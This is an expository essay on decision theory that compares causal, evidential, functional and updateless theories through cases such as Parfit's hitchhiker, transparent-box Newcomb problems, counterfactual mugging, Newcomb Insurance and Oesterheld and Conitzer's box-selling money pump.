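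Gauthier separates whether an act is best from whether a way of deliberating is best. Andreou thinks this contrast is too simple, because what someone is doing at a given moment usually extends beyond that moment. A person typing a word, for example, may be writing a book. Her most useful suggestion for the dispute between Gauthier and Parfit is to distinguish between evaluating things as wholes and evaluating them through time. If we evaluate both acts and ways of deliberating as wholes, or both through time, we will not get conflicting verdicts.

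In the toxin puzzle, the first method favours intending to drink and then drinking over doing neither. The second favours having the intention at midnight and losing it before the afternoon. Parfit's requirement of present usefulness implies the same for the man's disposition. Gauthier can therefore defend drinking as part of the best plan the man could deliberately adopt, while Parfit can criticise it as the worst thing the man could do that afternoon.

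Hoefer and colleagues compare a decision to a golf swing, which suggests one way to favour the whole plan. They imagine a golfer with an injured shoulder who tries to protect it by stopping her swing once she has hit the ball. She reasons that the follow-through can't affect the ball any more, and she hits one bad shot after another. If intending to drink the toxin and drinking it were related like this, the man could not have one without the other. But a golfer has no time to reconsider between hitting the ball and following through, whereas the man can wake up, find the million in his account and, with the billionaire's permission, decide not to drink.

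## Transparent boxes and the theories that choose a policy

In *Good and Real* (2006), Gary Drescher described a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The player can see what they contain before choosing, just as Kavka's man can check his bank balance before deciding whether to drink the toxin. One box holds $1,000. The other holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the player to leave the thousand behind on seeing both boxes full, and is empty otherwise. A player who finds both boxes full has to decide whether to take the thousand as well as the million.

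Yudkowsky and Soares consider this exactly equivalent to the choice the hitchhiker faces in town.

| | Hitchhiker | Transparent boxes |
|---|---|---|
| What the other party forecasts | Whether he would pay once in town | Whether he would leave the thousand on seeing both boxes full |
| What a favourable forecast brings | A lift, worth 1,000,000 | The million |
| What he then sees | He is in town | Both boxes are full |
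| What he can give up | The fare of 1,000 | The thousand |
| What an unfavourable forecast brings | Death in the desert | An empty box beside the thousand |

A traveller left behind by the driver has no decision left to make, but a player who sees an empty box can still take the thousand. Compared with the hitchhiker's case, this adds 1,000 to every outcome, so the difference favours neither choice.

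The predictor forecasts what the player would do *on seeing a full box*, and this condition matters. Some versions omit it, and the predictor fills the box if it expects the player to take one box. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) point out in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* that a contrary player could then falsify every forecast by leaving the thousand only when the million is missing. The driver avoids this problem because she predicts only what the traveller would do in town.

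CDT and EDT agents both take the thousand, because when they can see the million, taking both boxes brings $1,001,000 and leaving the thousand brings $1,000,000. But a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time usually foresees this and leaves the box empty, so these agents average $11,000. Players who would leave the thousand when they see the million average $990,010.

An EDT agent does better when it can't see into the boxes. It takes one box when they are opaque and averages $990,000, so before the prediction it would pay up to $979,000 to have them covered. Yudkowsky and Soares find this alarming because economists usually hold that a fully rational agent never expects new information to make it worse off. That principle holds for an agent dealing with nature, but in a game a player can easily be worse off for having information if the other players know he has it. Halperin suspected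 that the predictor is really a player in a game with the agent.

Some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people who imagine the boxes picture the money left behind, while people who imagine the hitchhiker picture a man dying of thirst. They also suggest that the hitchhiker's case has moral overtones, since a traveller who keeps his money betrays someone who saved his life. They conclude that we should put little trust in intuitions that are so sensitive to how a case is presented.

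The moral explanation may instead show that the two answers are consistent. Someone who thinks the traveller should pay may be imagining a man with a conscience, which changes the payoffs. In that case, thinking he should pay the driver doesn't support leaving the thousand. Some people also reject taking both boxes. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, reports that many of the one-boxers in an undergraduate class agreed, after some discussion, that their reasoning applied to transparent boxes too. Few of them were following EDT. They argued that committing to one box would make it likely that the million was there.

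### Deciding early and deciding late

Several theorists have tried to turn the students' thought into a decision procedure by which the traveller would pay even if he had never bound himself. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky approaches this by asking when the wish to bind oneself is a sign of a flaw in how one decides.

He borrows a game from McClennen. Row moves first and can either trust Column or guard against her. Column then plays fair or grabs. If Row trusts her, fair play gives Row 4 and Column 3, while grabbing gives Row 1 and Column 4. If Row guards, fair play gives Row 3 and Column 1, while grabbing gives each of them 2. Column gains by grabbing whatever Row has done, so Row guards and each gets 2, although both would prefer that Row trust and Column play fair. Column would gladly accept a device that stopped her from grabbing, even if it reduced her payoff from 3 to 2.8.

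Column doesn't expect her preferences to change. She wants to be bound because it will influence Row, so a resolution that Row couldn't detect would be useless to her. Ulysses has only himself to overcome, so a firm enough resolution would work for him. Yudkowsky allows that a defender of CDT can compare Newcomb's problem to Column's position. Resolving to take one box puts the million there only if the resolution is made early, so someone can consistently want the early resolution and reject the late decision.

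Yudkowsky replies that we should compare what people receive. The predictor foresees late decisions as well as early ones, so a person who takes one box gets the million whether he decided last year or on the spot. Yudkowsky argues that if the outcome depends only on what an agent does, and not on when it decided, an agent that would pay to decide early is dynamically inconsistent.

Yudkowsky invented Newcomb's Soda to show where the CDT agent's defence leads. Experimenters give each person one of two sodas at random. The first produces an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and the second an unconscious desire for vanilla. Anyone who drank the first soda will receive $1,000,000, and anyone who eats vanilla ice cream will receive $1,000. In earlier trials, 90 per cent of those who chose each flavour had drunk the matching soda. An EDT agent choosing its ice cream after drinking the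 soda therefore expects $900,000 from chocolate and $101,000 from vanilla. Before it drinks the soda, it expects $501,000 from committing itself to vanilla and $500,000 from committing itself to chocolate, so it would like to bind itself to vanilla.

The EDT agent can also offer the excuse that its late decision carries news that its early one did not. Yudkowsky thinks that anyone who rejects this excuse should also reject the CDT agent's excuse about causes. He admits that he has not yet made the case for judging by outcomes alone. He also tried both problems on four friends. All four settled on vanilla, and three took one box. A sample of four proves very little, but it illustrates that people can take one box without reasoning as EDT requires.

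His timeless decision theory fits the friends' answers. It counts everything that depends on the agent's computation as a consequence of the decision. This includes an accurate forecast but not the soda.

### Leaving the observation out

That is not enough to make a traveller pay once he can see that he is in town. If he takes his rescue as given, he still does better by keeping the money, however he thinks about his computation. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, which he proposed in 2009, addresses this problem by having the agent compare policies using the beliefs it had before its present observation. The agent then does what the best policy prescribes for that observation.

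If the driver is right 99 per cent of the time, the policy "If I reach town, pay" is worth 0.99 × 999,000 = 989,010, and the policy of keeping the money is worth 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000. The traveller follows the better policy, so he pays.

An updateless agent responds to what it sees, but what it sees never changes how it ranks its policies. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, imagines someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, then tasted both and found that he prefers hummus. MacAskill argues that the person's original beliefs would absurdly make avocado the better choice. Abram Demski, who defends updateless theories, replies that the best policy by those original beliefs was to eat whichever sandwich the person turned out to like. The cyclist with an instruction for every kind of weather uses information in the same way.

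Demski adds that the idea requires nothing unusual when a single agent faces a decision tree with known probabilities. The agent picks the plan with the highest expected value at the start, and drops backward induction's requirement that the plan also be best from every later point.

### FDT step by step

Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory puts the two ideas together. An FDT agent proceeds as follows.

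1. It builds a model of the world that includes, besides ordinary causes and effects, the output of its own decision procedure for each thing it might observe, and whatever depends on those outputs.
2. It finds the output that corresponds to its actual observation, such as "what my procedure returns when I am in town".
3. For each possible act, it sets that output to the act, recalculates everything that depends on it, and leaves the rest of the model alone.
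4. It works out the expected value in each case and performs the act with the highest.

If V is the value of the outcome, E stands for expected value, and do(…) means setting something by hand and recalculating only what depends on it, we can compare the two formulas:

CDT value of act a after observing x = E[V | do(act = a), x]

FDT value of act a after observing x = E[V | do(output for x = a)]

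The CDT agent holds x fixed as a fact about the world. The FDT agent uses x only to decide which output to set. (Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that compares whole policies, but it gives the same results here.)

If the FDT traveller, once in town, sets the output to "pay", the driver has a 99 per cent chance of foreseeing payment and rescuing him, so paying is worth 989,010. If he sets it to "keep the money", the driver probably foresees that too, and the value is only 10,000, so he pays. These figures are the same as the updateless ones.

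In calculating the second value, he gives himself a 99 per cent chance of being in the desert, even though he may be looking at a cash machine. He does this because he thinks that if his procedure returned a different answer, an accurate forecast of it would have been different too, not because he believes that he is in the desert or that paying sends a signal into the past. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6,288 and 1,048. It would be odd to imagine one displaying a different total while the other still displayed the original one.

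FDT doesn't always recommend keeping a promise. In Parfit's own story, where much less is at stake, an FDT traveller breaks his promise to pay unless the driver's predictions are more than 75 per cent accurate, because a policy of paying is worthwhile only above that level.

FDT also applies to threats. In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, a blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret unless the victim sends her $1,000. Publication would cost the victim and the blackmailer $1,000,000 each. She runs the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay. If she wrongly predicts payment from 0.09 per cent of people who would refuse, refusing costs $900 on average. This is less than the $1,000 that a payer loses, so an FDT agent refuses even after receiving the blackmail letter. If the error rate is 0.11 per cent, refusing costs $1,100 on average and the agent pays. Under Gauthier's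 1994 test, the victim should pay even at the lower rate, because once his policy of refusing has failed to deter the blackmailer, he is worse off keeping to it than if he had never had it.

Whether an FDT agent drinks Kavka's toxin depends on how closely the scanner's reading is tied to the afternoon's decision. If an agent can't intend at midnight to do something its decision procedure will reject the next day, drinking is worth $990,000 and not drinking is worth nothing. If the agent can sometimes form the intention and then drop it, the case for drinking is weaker.

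### Which ingredient pays the driver?

An FDT agent differs from a CDT agent in two ways. It treats accurate forecasts, and the behaviour of its copies, as depending on what its decision procedure returns. It also evaluates its answer from the standpoint it had before the observation. MacDermott and colleagues separate these differences using mechanised causal graphs.

An ordinary causal graph of Newcomb's problem has points for the decision, the prediction and the payoff, joined by arrows that show what influences what. A mechanised graph adds a point for whatever governs each of these. The agent's decision rule, which here is its policy, governs the decision. The prediction depends on this rule, not on the decision. A CDT agent adjusts only the decision, so the prediction doesn't change. An *updateless* CDT agent adjusts the rule and no longer holds its observation fixed, so both the prediction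 and the decision change.

| Procedure | Holds the observation fixed? | Opaque boxes | Transparent boxes, both full |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Yes | Takes one | Takes both |
| CDT | Yes | Takes both | Takes both |
| FDT altered to hold the observation fixed | Yes | Takes one | Takes both |
| Updateless EDT | No | Takes one | Takes one |
| Updateless CDT | No | Takes one | Takes one |
| FDT | No | Takes one | Takes one |

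The results for transparent boxes carry over to the traveller in town. He pays under all three updateless procedures and doesn't pay under the three that hold the observation fixed. FDT's notion of dependence is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for paying the driver. That notion does matter in a prisoners' dilemma between copies, where updateless CDT recommends defecting and FDT recommends cooperating. Choosing between rules instead of acts isn't sufficient for paying either, because a traveller who compares rules while taking it as given that he is in town still finds that keeping the money is worth 1,000 more.

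MacDermott and colleagues' analysis supports Halperin's diagnosis of the hitchhiker. An updateless CDT traveller makes the calculation that Kydland and Prescott recommended to governments, which includes what other people did earlier because they foresaw his later choice. The driver's forecast is an ordinary effect of the kind of person the traveller was when the driver looked at him. But Kydland and Prescott wanted a government to bind itself to the resulting policy, while an updateless agent follows it without being bound.

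Ordinary CDT does not support that last step. Once in town, the traveller can't alter the rule that the driver read in his face hours ago, and if he reviews the rule now, dropping it will save him 1,000. An updateless CDT agent evaluates its rules as if the driver had not yet looked. This approach needs a justification, and Yudkowsky and Soares's main one is that such agents end up better off.

Leaving the observation out also fixes a fault in EDT. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a homeowner who has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor who knows the truth sends her a letter only if either she has no termites and will pay him $1,000 on reading it, or she has termites and will not pay. An EDT agent that receives the letter pays because, given the letter, paying proves that the house has no termites. If the chance of termites is one in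 ten, a policy of paying costs $900 on average and does not make termites any less likely. An updateless EDT agent refuses to pay because it compares the policies as they stood before the letter arrived.

MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT and requires less knowledge. An EDT agent needs to know only correlations, which it can learn by observing similar agents. A CDT agent needs to know the effects of acts, which experimenters could in principle find by assigning acts at random. An FDT agent needs to know how the world would differ if a procedure returned a different answer everywhere, and nobody can yet describe an experiment that would show this.

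### The bomb in the box

Schwarz thinks the blackmail victim should pay a dollar to escape ruin, but he admits that this verdict will not persuade anyone who accepts FDT. MacAskill uses the following case to try to make the theory's implications harder to accept.

The last person in the universe faces two open boxes, Left and Right. Left contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, long dead, simulated her and put the bomb in Left only if the simulation chose Right. It made a mistake once in a trillion trillion cases. It left a note explaining that it expected her to choose Right, and she can see the bomb. She will never meet another predictor.

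An FDT agent takes Left. Someone who would take Right on seeing the bomb almost always finds it there and pays $100, whereas someone who would take Left almost always finds no bomb and pays nothing. The second person burns only once in a trillion trillion times. If death is as bad as losing $1,000,000, as in the hitchhiker's case, the expected cost of that risk is a billionth of a billionth of a dollar. Burning would have to be worse than losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars before FDT favoured Right. People run far greater risks to save $100 whenever they cross a road to a cheaper shop, so most of us, if we chose a policy in advance, would choose to take Left. However, an agent who already sees the bomb will burn if they follow that policy.

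MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs is that an agent who is certain of her situation, and of what each act would bring, should choose the act that brings the most. It also implies that a selfish traveller already in town should keep his money. Anyone who thinks he should pay has already rejected the principle, so it can't settle the dispute on its own. The case is more persuasive than the principle because it can trouble people who were content for the traveller to pay.

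They need not give up that view. The traveller's arrival in town is a sign that his policy has worked, whereas the bomb is a sign that the policy of taking Left has failed. Under Gauthier's test, the traveller pays and the woman takes Right, since she would be worse off burning than if she had never had the policy. She will almost always pay $100 as a result, because the predictor will foresee that she would take Right and leave her a bomb. So the bomb case counts against the updateless claim that an agent should always follow the policy that was best in advance, whatever she observes, but not against every reason for paying the driver.

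Demski compares the objection to a complaint from a gambler who accepted excellent odds and lost. The problem stipulates that anyone who takes Left has only a one in a trillion trillion chance of facing the bomb, and he thinks an agent should weight that outcome accordingly. He also holds that a decision problem is incomplete unless it specifies how agents come to be in it, and that we should judge agents by how they do across that whole set-up. But the case is disturbing because the woman can still save her life for $100, whereas a gambler who has lost can do nothing about it.

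Another reader asks what the simulation saw. If it saw no bomb, the prediction doesn't depend on how the woman responds to a bomb, and an updateless agent would take Right. FDT favours Left only if the simulation saw a bomb too. In that case a woman who sees a bomb can't be sure that she isn't the simulation, as in Neal's version of Newcomb's problem. This gives her a reason to take Left if she cares about the real woman whichever one she is, but not if she cares only about herself. As a simulation she has nothing to lose by either choice, and as the real woman she would burn if she took Left. The reader concludes that updateless theories in effect require an agent to be altruistic towards its copies, so they don't suit people who are selfish in this way.

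One could also reply that even such a person would want to bind herself to Left before opening her eyes. She can answer that she didn't bind herself. This raises the same question as the case of the traveller, who would also have liked to bind himself but didn't.

### What counts as the same procedure?

MacAskill's other main objection concerns FDT's notion of dependence. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one does not. If the sign has its usual meaning abroad, the foreign calculator is computing the negative of each answer. If people there use it to mark positive numbers, the two machines are doing the same sums in different notation. MacAskill thinks there is no further fact about which procedure the foreign machine is really running. If so, there may be no fact about whether a predictor ran the agent's procedure, or about what an FDT agent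 should do.

Loose standards also cause a problem. If some process in the American economy happened to match the structure of the agent's procedure, imagining a different output would mean imagining a different economy. Demski accepts that a satisfactory account must rule this out, and that nobody has one yet. He points out that people who think suffering depends on which computation a brain is performing also need facts about which computation that is. They therefore share the problem, but that doesn't solve it.

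Many predictors don't run anything like the agent's procedure. MacAskill describes one who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. On the most natural reading of FDT, the link between this prediction and the agent's choice is only statistical, so an FDT agent takes both boxes. Demski thinks that may be the right answer for such weak predictors. MacAskill replies that the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked.

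Yudkowsky's driver, who reads small movements of the face, doesn't simulate the traveller either. If FDT requires her to have a copy of his decision procedure in her head, an FDT traveller might refuse to pay and be left to die. Updateless CDT avoids this difficulty as long as the traveller's policy affects his face. He knows whether he is going to pay, and the driver can see it in his expression. If she judged him by his accent instead, his policy would have no effect on her, and an updateless CDT traveller would keep the money. That seems a sensible distinction, and we can make it without settling what foreign calculators compute.

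A related difficulty is how to make sense of a procedure returning an answer other than the one it does return. For a fixed procedure and a fixed input, this is as impossible as 6,288 and 1,048 having a different sum. Schwarz observes that mathematicians accept anything as a consequence of a mathematical falsehood. By that standard, if FDT returned "take both", the box would be both empty and full. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a good account of such suppositions their theory's main drawback relative to CDT. They add that mathematicians reason comfortably about whether the twin prime conjecture is false, although either the conjecture or its denial is probably a contradiction. An agent that is still deliberating is in a similar position, since it doesn't yet know its answer. But Yudkowsky and Soares also want an agent to keep imagining the alternative when it is almost certain of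 its answer, and the comparison helps less in that case.

Schwarz asks why the impossible supposition is needed. An agent could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who pays, which is an ordinary possibility. MacDermott and colleagues do something similar when they let an agent choose its decision rule.

### Which agents do better?

The argument that FDT agents end up with more depends on which problems they are likely to meet. Schwarz describes Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon fills the opaque box only for people who would take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in this version, but those who would take one in the original get $1,000, and those who would take two get $1,001,000. Schwarz argues that we can't tell which disposition pays better without knowing whether this demon or the original one is more common.

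Yudkowsky and Soares claim success only in what they call fair problems, in which the outcome depends on how the agent behaves in the problem at hand. The Revenge isn't fair by this standard, because it rewards behaviour in another problem. But they acknowledge that they can't yet define fairness exactly. If somebody punishes everyone who acts as a particular FDT agent would, that agent always loses, although the punishment depends only on behaviour. One of Schwarz's readers answers more practically that people constantly decide whether to trust one another, while vengeful demons are rare. Schwarz replies, much as he did about blackmail, that what real people care about may explain everyday trust without a new decision theory.

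In another of Schwarz's cases, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT, and he would rather exist miserably than not exist. If FDT recommended having no children, he would probably never have been born, so under FDT he has them. He would remain childless and be happier if he took his own existence as given or thought his policy had no influence on his father's, but under FDT he does neither. A reader replies that the FDT family is at least more likely to exist. Schwarz sees no meaningful statistical sense in which its members do better.

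MacAskill prefers a global form of CDT, which assesses both dispositions and acts by what they cause. On this view, it is right to be the kind of person who pays drivers, but the right act once in town is to keep the money. This is very close to Parfit's rational irrationality, though MacAskill dislikes that description because no single thing is both rational and irrational. Demski replies that FDT attracts him because it removes this conflict between the best disposition and the best act. Under FDT, the best procedure selects the best policies, which consist of the best acts. A CDT agent that could choose a procedure for later problems would often abandon CDT, while an FDT agent would keep FDT.

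The disagreement has continued in much the same terms. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) argues that FDT is too underspecified to give real recommendations, and also that it gives extremely implausible ones. Both criticisms can hold, because it is fairly clear what an FDT agent would do in the bomb problem, which stipulates a simulation, but much less clear with other kinds of predictor. The essay also argues that decision theories are about which decisions are wise, not about which dispositions are desirable or how to program an AI. One reader complained that this wins the argument by definition. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”*, a post published the following month, proposes a name that would bring the updateless theories closer to Halperin's. Under either view, an agent who had the chance to bind himself before the driver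 looked would pay, so the views disagree only about a traveller who never had that chance.

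## Counterfactual mugging and the authority of the earlier plan

In Parfit's hitchhiker, a traveller who pays the driver without having bound himself to do so has already received his lift. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a man who must decide whether to pay although he has received nothing and never will. A predictor that never lies tells him it has just tossed a fair coin. On heads, it would have given him $10,000, but only if it predicted that he would hand over $100 on tails. The coin came up tails, and the predictor now asks for the $100. He will never meet it again, and nothing else depends on his answer.

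Before the toss, a plan to pay on tails is worth

½ × 10,000 − ½ × 100 = $4,950

and a plan to refuse is worth nothing. Once the coin has landed tails, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is still worth nothing. If the man had known about the game in time, he could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 if he refused, which would have made paying the cheaper choice. But he first hears of it after the toss. Nesov also stipulates that the coin is deterministic, so nobody can defend paying by appealing to a parallel world in which it landed heads.

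Neither CDT nor EDT recommends paying. Paying causes nothing good, and an agent who already knows how the coin fell learns nothing more about its fortune from its own choice. An updateless agent pays because it ranks policies using the beliefs it had before learning the result. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, it is unclear what timeless decision theory recommends.

LessWrong, the forum where the case appeared, also reports Yudkowsky's argument that most people would say yes if they regularly met such predictors. Someone who met one every week and always paid when asked would gain an average of $4,950 per meeting. Even a CDT agent would pay if each payment made the predictor more likely to expect payment next time. The puzzle is whether to pay when there is only one meeting.

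### Paying for a gamble one has lost

The traveller pays for a ride he has received, whereas the man with the coin would be paying for a gamble he has lost. If a thousand payers and a thousand refusers play, about 500 of the payers win $10,000 and the rest lose $100, while the refusers neither gain nor lose anything. But the man deciding whether to pay has already seen the coin, so he knows he isn't one of the winners.

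The cases also differ when the prediction is perfect. A driver who predicts perfectly never brings a refuser to town, so a traveller who is in town and expects to refuse must be wrong about what he will do or about her accuracy. In counterfactual mugging, even with a perfect predictor, the coin lands tails for refusers half the time, and they then keep their $100.

One of Nesov's readers tried to make paying seem natural. A company sells a hundred tickets at $100 each, one of which wins $10,000. Only two remain, with the prize unclaimed, when the company's van reaches your house. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you, and it loses. He asks you for the $100. The ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it, and it seems right to pay him back. Other readers objected that you have a friendship with Bob to protect, and that he might have given you the prize whether or not you would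 have covered a loss. Bob also spent $100, whereas the predictor has spent nothing.

Another reader imagines the predictor arriving after the coin lands heads and explaining that it would have handed over $10,000 if it hadn't foreseen a refusal. Anyone would then wish he were a person who pays. The reader concludes that if you want to be someone who does a certain thing in a certain situation, you should do it when the situation arises. Parfit rejects this inference in the coconut case, where a man had good reason to become someone who ignores threats, but no good reason to ignore a threat when doing so would kill him.

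In a variation on the game, the predictor asks for $100 however the coin lands, and then gives $10,000 to anyone who would have paid if it had landed the other way. People who would refuse either way get nothing and people who would pay either way gain $9,900, so luck plays no part in either outcome. Even here, someone who has seen the coin would be $100 better off refusing, provided that this didn't change what he would have done had it landed the other way. He and the person he would have been are like two players in a prisoners' dilemma, because each gains if the other pays. In the original game, the person who sees tails can't gain in this way, because only the person who sees heads can collect the reward.

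### When the policy has already failed

Under Gauthier's 1994 test, the man should refuse, because paying leaves him $100 worse off than if he had never had a policy of paying. He is like the neighbour whose threat to abandon the lane has failed.

Gauthier restricts an agent's later choices only if the agent has already done something he could not have done while intending to act otherwise, such as giving a sincere assurance. The man has done nothing like that, so strictly speaking he has no commitment to test, and he should do whatever is best from now on.

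Advance notice wouldn't help him. He could foresee that after tails he would have good reason to drop any commitment to pay, so he couldn't make it sincerely, and he would miss a gamble worth $4,950. The farmer with the risky harvest had the same problem. Gauthier's remedy of testing general policies would let a man who had already won $10,000 from several such predictors pay on the day he lost, but it doesn't help someone who meets only one and loses. Gauthier concedes that because people deliberate from different standpoints at different times, no account of their reasons can guarantee that following those reasons will always offer them the best life they could expect.

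### Which earlier beliefs?

Updateless agents can accept the gamble, but they need to know which of their earlier beliefs to use. One of Nesov's readers added a second predictor, No-mega, to the original, Omega. No-mega asks for nothing and gives $10,000 only to people who would have refused to pay Omega.

Suppose someone will meet exactly one of the two predictors, and let p be the chance that it is No-mega. Being a payer is worth $4,950 × (1 − p), and being a refuser is worth $10,000p. Being a payer is better if p is below 4,950/14,950, or about 33 per cent. One reader got 9/29, or 31 per cent, by counting the $100 as $1,000. The table starts with the two predictors equally likely and shows how the comparison changes as the person learns more.

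| What the person knows | Value of being a payer | Value of being a refuser |
|---|---|---|
| One of the predictors will come | $2,475 | $5,000 |
| Omega has come, and the coin has not landed | $4,950 | 0 |
| Omega has come, and the coin landed tails | −$100 | 0 |

Only the middle standpoint favours paying. Nesov replies that one should commit to paying only in the situation he described, not to giving money to anyone who asks. In that situation Omega has certainly come, so it seems odd to worry about No-mega. But an agent that ignores how the coin landed because it landed after some earlier date must also ignore Omega's arrival if Omega came after that date. A defender of paying therefore has to explain why the agent may take account of Omega's arrival but not of the coin.

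An updateless agent could consistently go back to the first standpoint and refuse to pay. Its answer to Omega would then depend on how likely it once thought it was to meet a different predictor, which never came. Schwarz's "Newcomb's Revenge" showed that the most profitable disposition depends on which predictors are common. Here, what the agent should do depends on its old opinion about which predictors are common, even if it now knows better.

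Going back further, to the beliefs the agent had before it learned anything, doesn't obviously help, because nobody remembers having such beliefs and different people might reconstruct them differently. The $4,950 also depends on a particular kind of ignorance. Since the coin is deterministic, someone who knew enough physics beforehand would have been certain of tails and seen no value in the gamble. If the predictor had instead used a distant digit of π, with odd digits counting as tails, an agent that had calculated the digit would have to act on what it believed before doing so.

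Choosing a date is also difficult for a CDT agent that follows whatever plan it would have committed to before its first decision. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) imagine such an agent deciding on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint. A predictor examines the agent on Friday, and on Saturday the agent faces Newcomb's problem. Its first decision came before the prediction, so it takes one box. Without the peppermint choice, its first decision would have been on Saturday, and it would have taken both boxes. That choice affects nothing else, so it seems a poor reason to give up $1,000.

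### Newcomb Insurance

An agent could avoid these difficulties by giving earlier plans no authority, unless rationality requires its acts to fit the best plan. Ahmed argues in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) that defenders of CDT should accept such a requirement, because they are committed to it by their usual defence of two-boxing, that one shouldn't choose an act one knows to be worse than an alternative. His example, Newcomb Insurance, is meant to show that CDT violates the requirement.

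The transparent box is now empty, and the opaque box contains $100 if the predictor expected one-boxing and nothing otherwise. After choosing, but before looking inside, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. The table shows the total for each combination.

| Plan | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
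|---|---|---|
| One box, bet it was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet it was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet it was right | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet it was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

The agent is almost certain that the predictor has foreseen its choice, so a CDT agent will bet that the prediction was right, and it knows this when it chooses its boxes. If it thinks the predictor expected one-boxing, it takes one box, because that brings $125 and taking both brings $25. If it thinks the predictor expected two-boxing, it takes both. Either way, it would have made $50 more, whatever the prediction was, by making the opposite choice of boxes and betting against the predictor.

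This counts against CDT by its own standards, but it doesn't always lose the agent money. A one-boxer who bets on the predictor nearly always gets $125, as an EDT agent does. Anyone who followed the supposedly better plan of taking both boxes and betting against the predictor would nearly always lose $25. The objection is stronger against a CDT agent that takes both boxes, because it accepts a certain $25 when it could have had a certain $75.

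Schwarz, in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, replies that an agent controls only its present act and should treat its later acts like those of another person. When two players defect in a prisoners' dilemma, both would have done better if both had cooperated, but neither could have brought that about alone. Likewise, an agent choosing its boxes can't make itself bet against the predictor later, and an agent placing its bet can't change which boxes it took. Each act can therefore be right even though the series isn't the best. Weirich (2015), in a review of Ahmed's book, similarly argues that agents control a series of choices only indirectly, so we should judge the series by the acts in it.

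A parallel debate about beliefs gives some support to this comparison with other people. In *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, Easwaran and Stern start from David Christensen's observation that groups can suffer when their members' beliefs don't fit together, although rationality doesn't generally require one person's beliefs to fit another's. They conclude there is no general rational pressure on a single person's beliefs to fit together over time either, though there is in particular cases.

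Newcomb Insurance still troubles Schwarz, because the agent's preferences stay the same and it learns nothing relevant between choosing its boxes and betting. If it made both choices at once, CDT would never permit it to bet on the predictor. If it could also choose its boxes by tossing a coin whose result the predictor can't foresee, the best plan by CDT's measure would be to toss the coin and bet against the predictor, worth $75 on average. But under the version of CDT that Schwarz prefers, an agent making the choices one at a time takes one box, bets on the predictor and expects $125. He accepts that the right acts here differ from the best plan. He adds that the agent has no reason to regret taking one box, since if it had taken both it would still have bet on the predictor, and so would have won $25, not $175.

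Schwarz's argument works if a decision now can't settle what the agent will do later. McClennen and Gauthier would reject that assumption, because they think a resolute agent can adopt a plan and carry it out. Schwarz himself would use the combined table for an agent that could settle both choices at once.

### Eve and the apple

If an agent can't settle its later choices in advance, it may make a ruinous series of choices without any one of them being a mistake. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) discusses an example by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them all to Eve within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, so the whole apple is worth 1. If she takes infinitely many pieces, God will expel her from Eden, which is worth −10. Taking any given piece makes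 her slightly better off, whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and ends up with −9. If she could bind herself to stop after twenty pieces, she would have almost the whole apple and stay in Eden.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne blame Eve's bad result on her inability to bind herself, not on her theory of choice. Meacham turns their response into the principle that a bad result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. He notes that the principle needs restricting, or it would excuse a theory on which such agents should do whatever is worst for them. He also thinks we should reject it, because it resembles an earlier attempt to excuse theories by appealing to options that mix several acts, and has similar faults.

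Halperin's advice to look for ways to bind oneself is sound for Eve whether or not the principle is true. The dispute is about what she should do if she can't bind herself. If accepting each piece is right when considered separately, she has no reason to refuse any of them, even though she knows where accepting them all will lead.

### Selling boxes to a CDT agent

Oesterheld and Conitzer describe an offer that makes a CDT agent lose money on average through a single choice. Two boxes cost $1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. The seller has already put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. She and the buyer both think her prediction has a 75 per cent chance of being right, and he has no way to choose at random. Any box he buys therefore contains the $3 only a quarter of the time, so he loses an average of $1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25.

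A CDT buyer buys a box anyway. The seller can't have predicted that he would buy both, so at least one box is full. His probabilities that each box is full must therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is ½ or more. If he treats the contents as fixed, he expects an average profit of at least ½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50 from that box. Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that it is probably empty. An EDT buyer counts his own choice as evidence from the start and buys nothing.

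In a second version, the seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The buyer can't commit to buying nothing, and he foresees that he will buy a box and lose $0.25 on average, so he pays. He is certain to lose $0.20, although he could have kept all his money by declining both offers. The same thing happens if he follows EDT on Monday but knows he will follow CDT on Tuesday.

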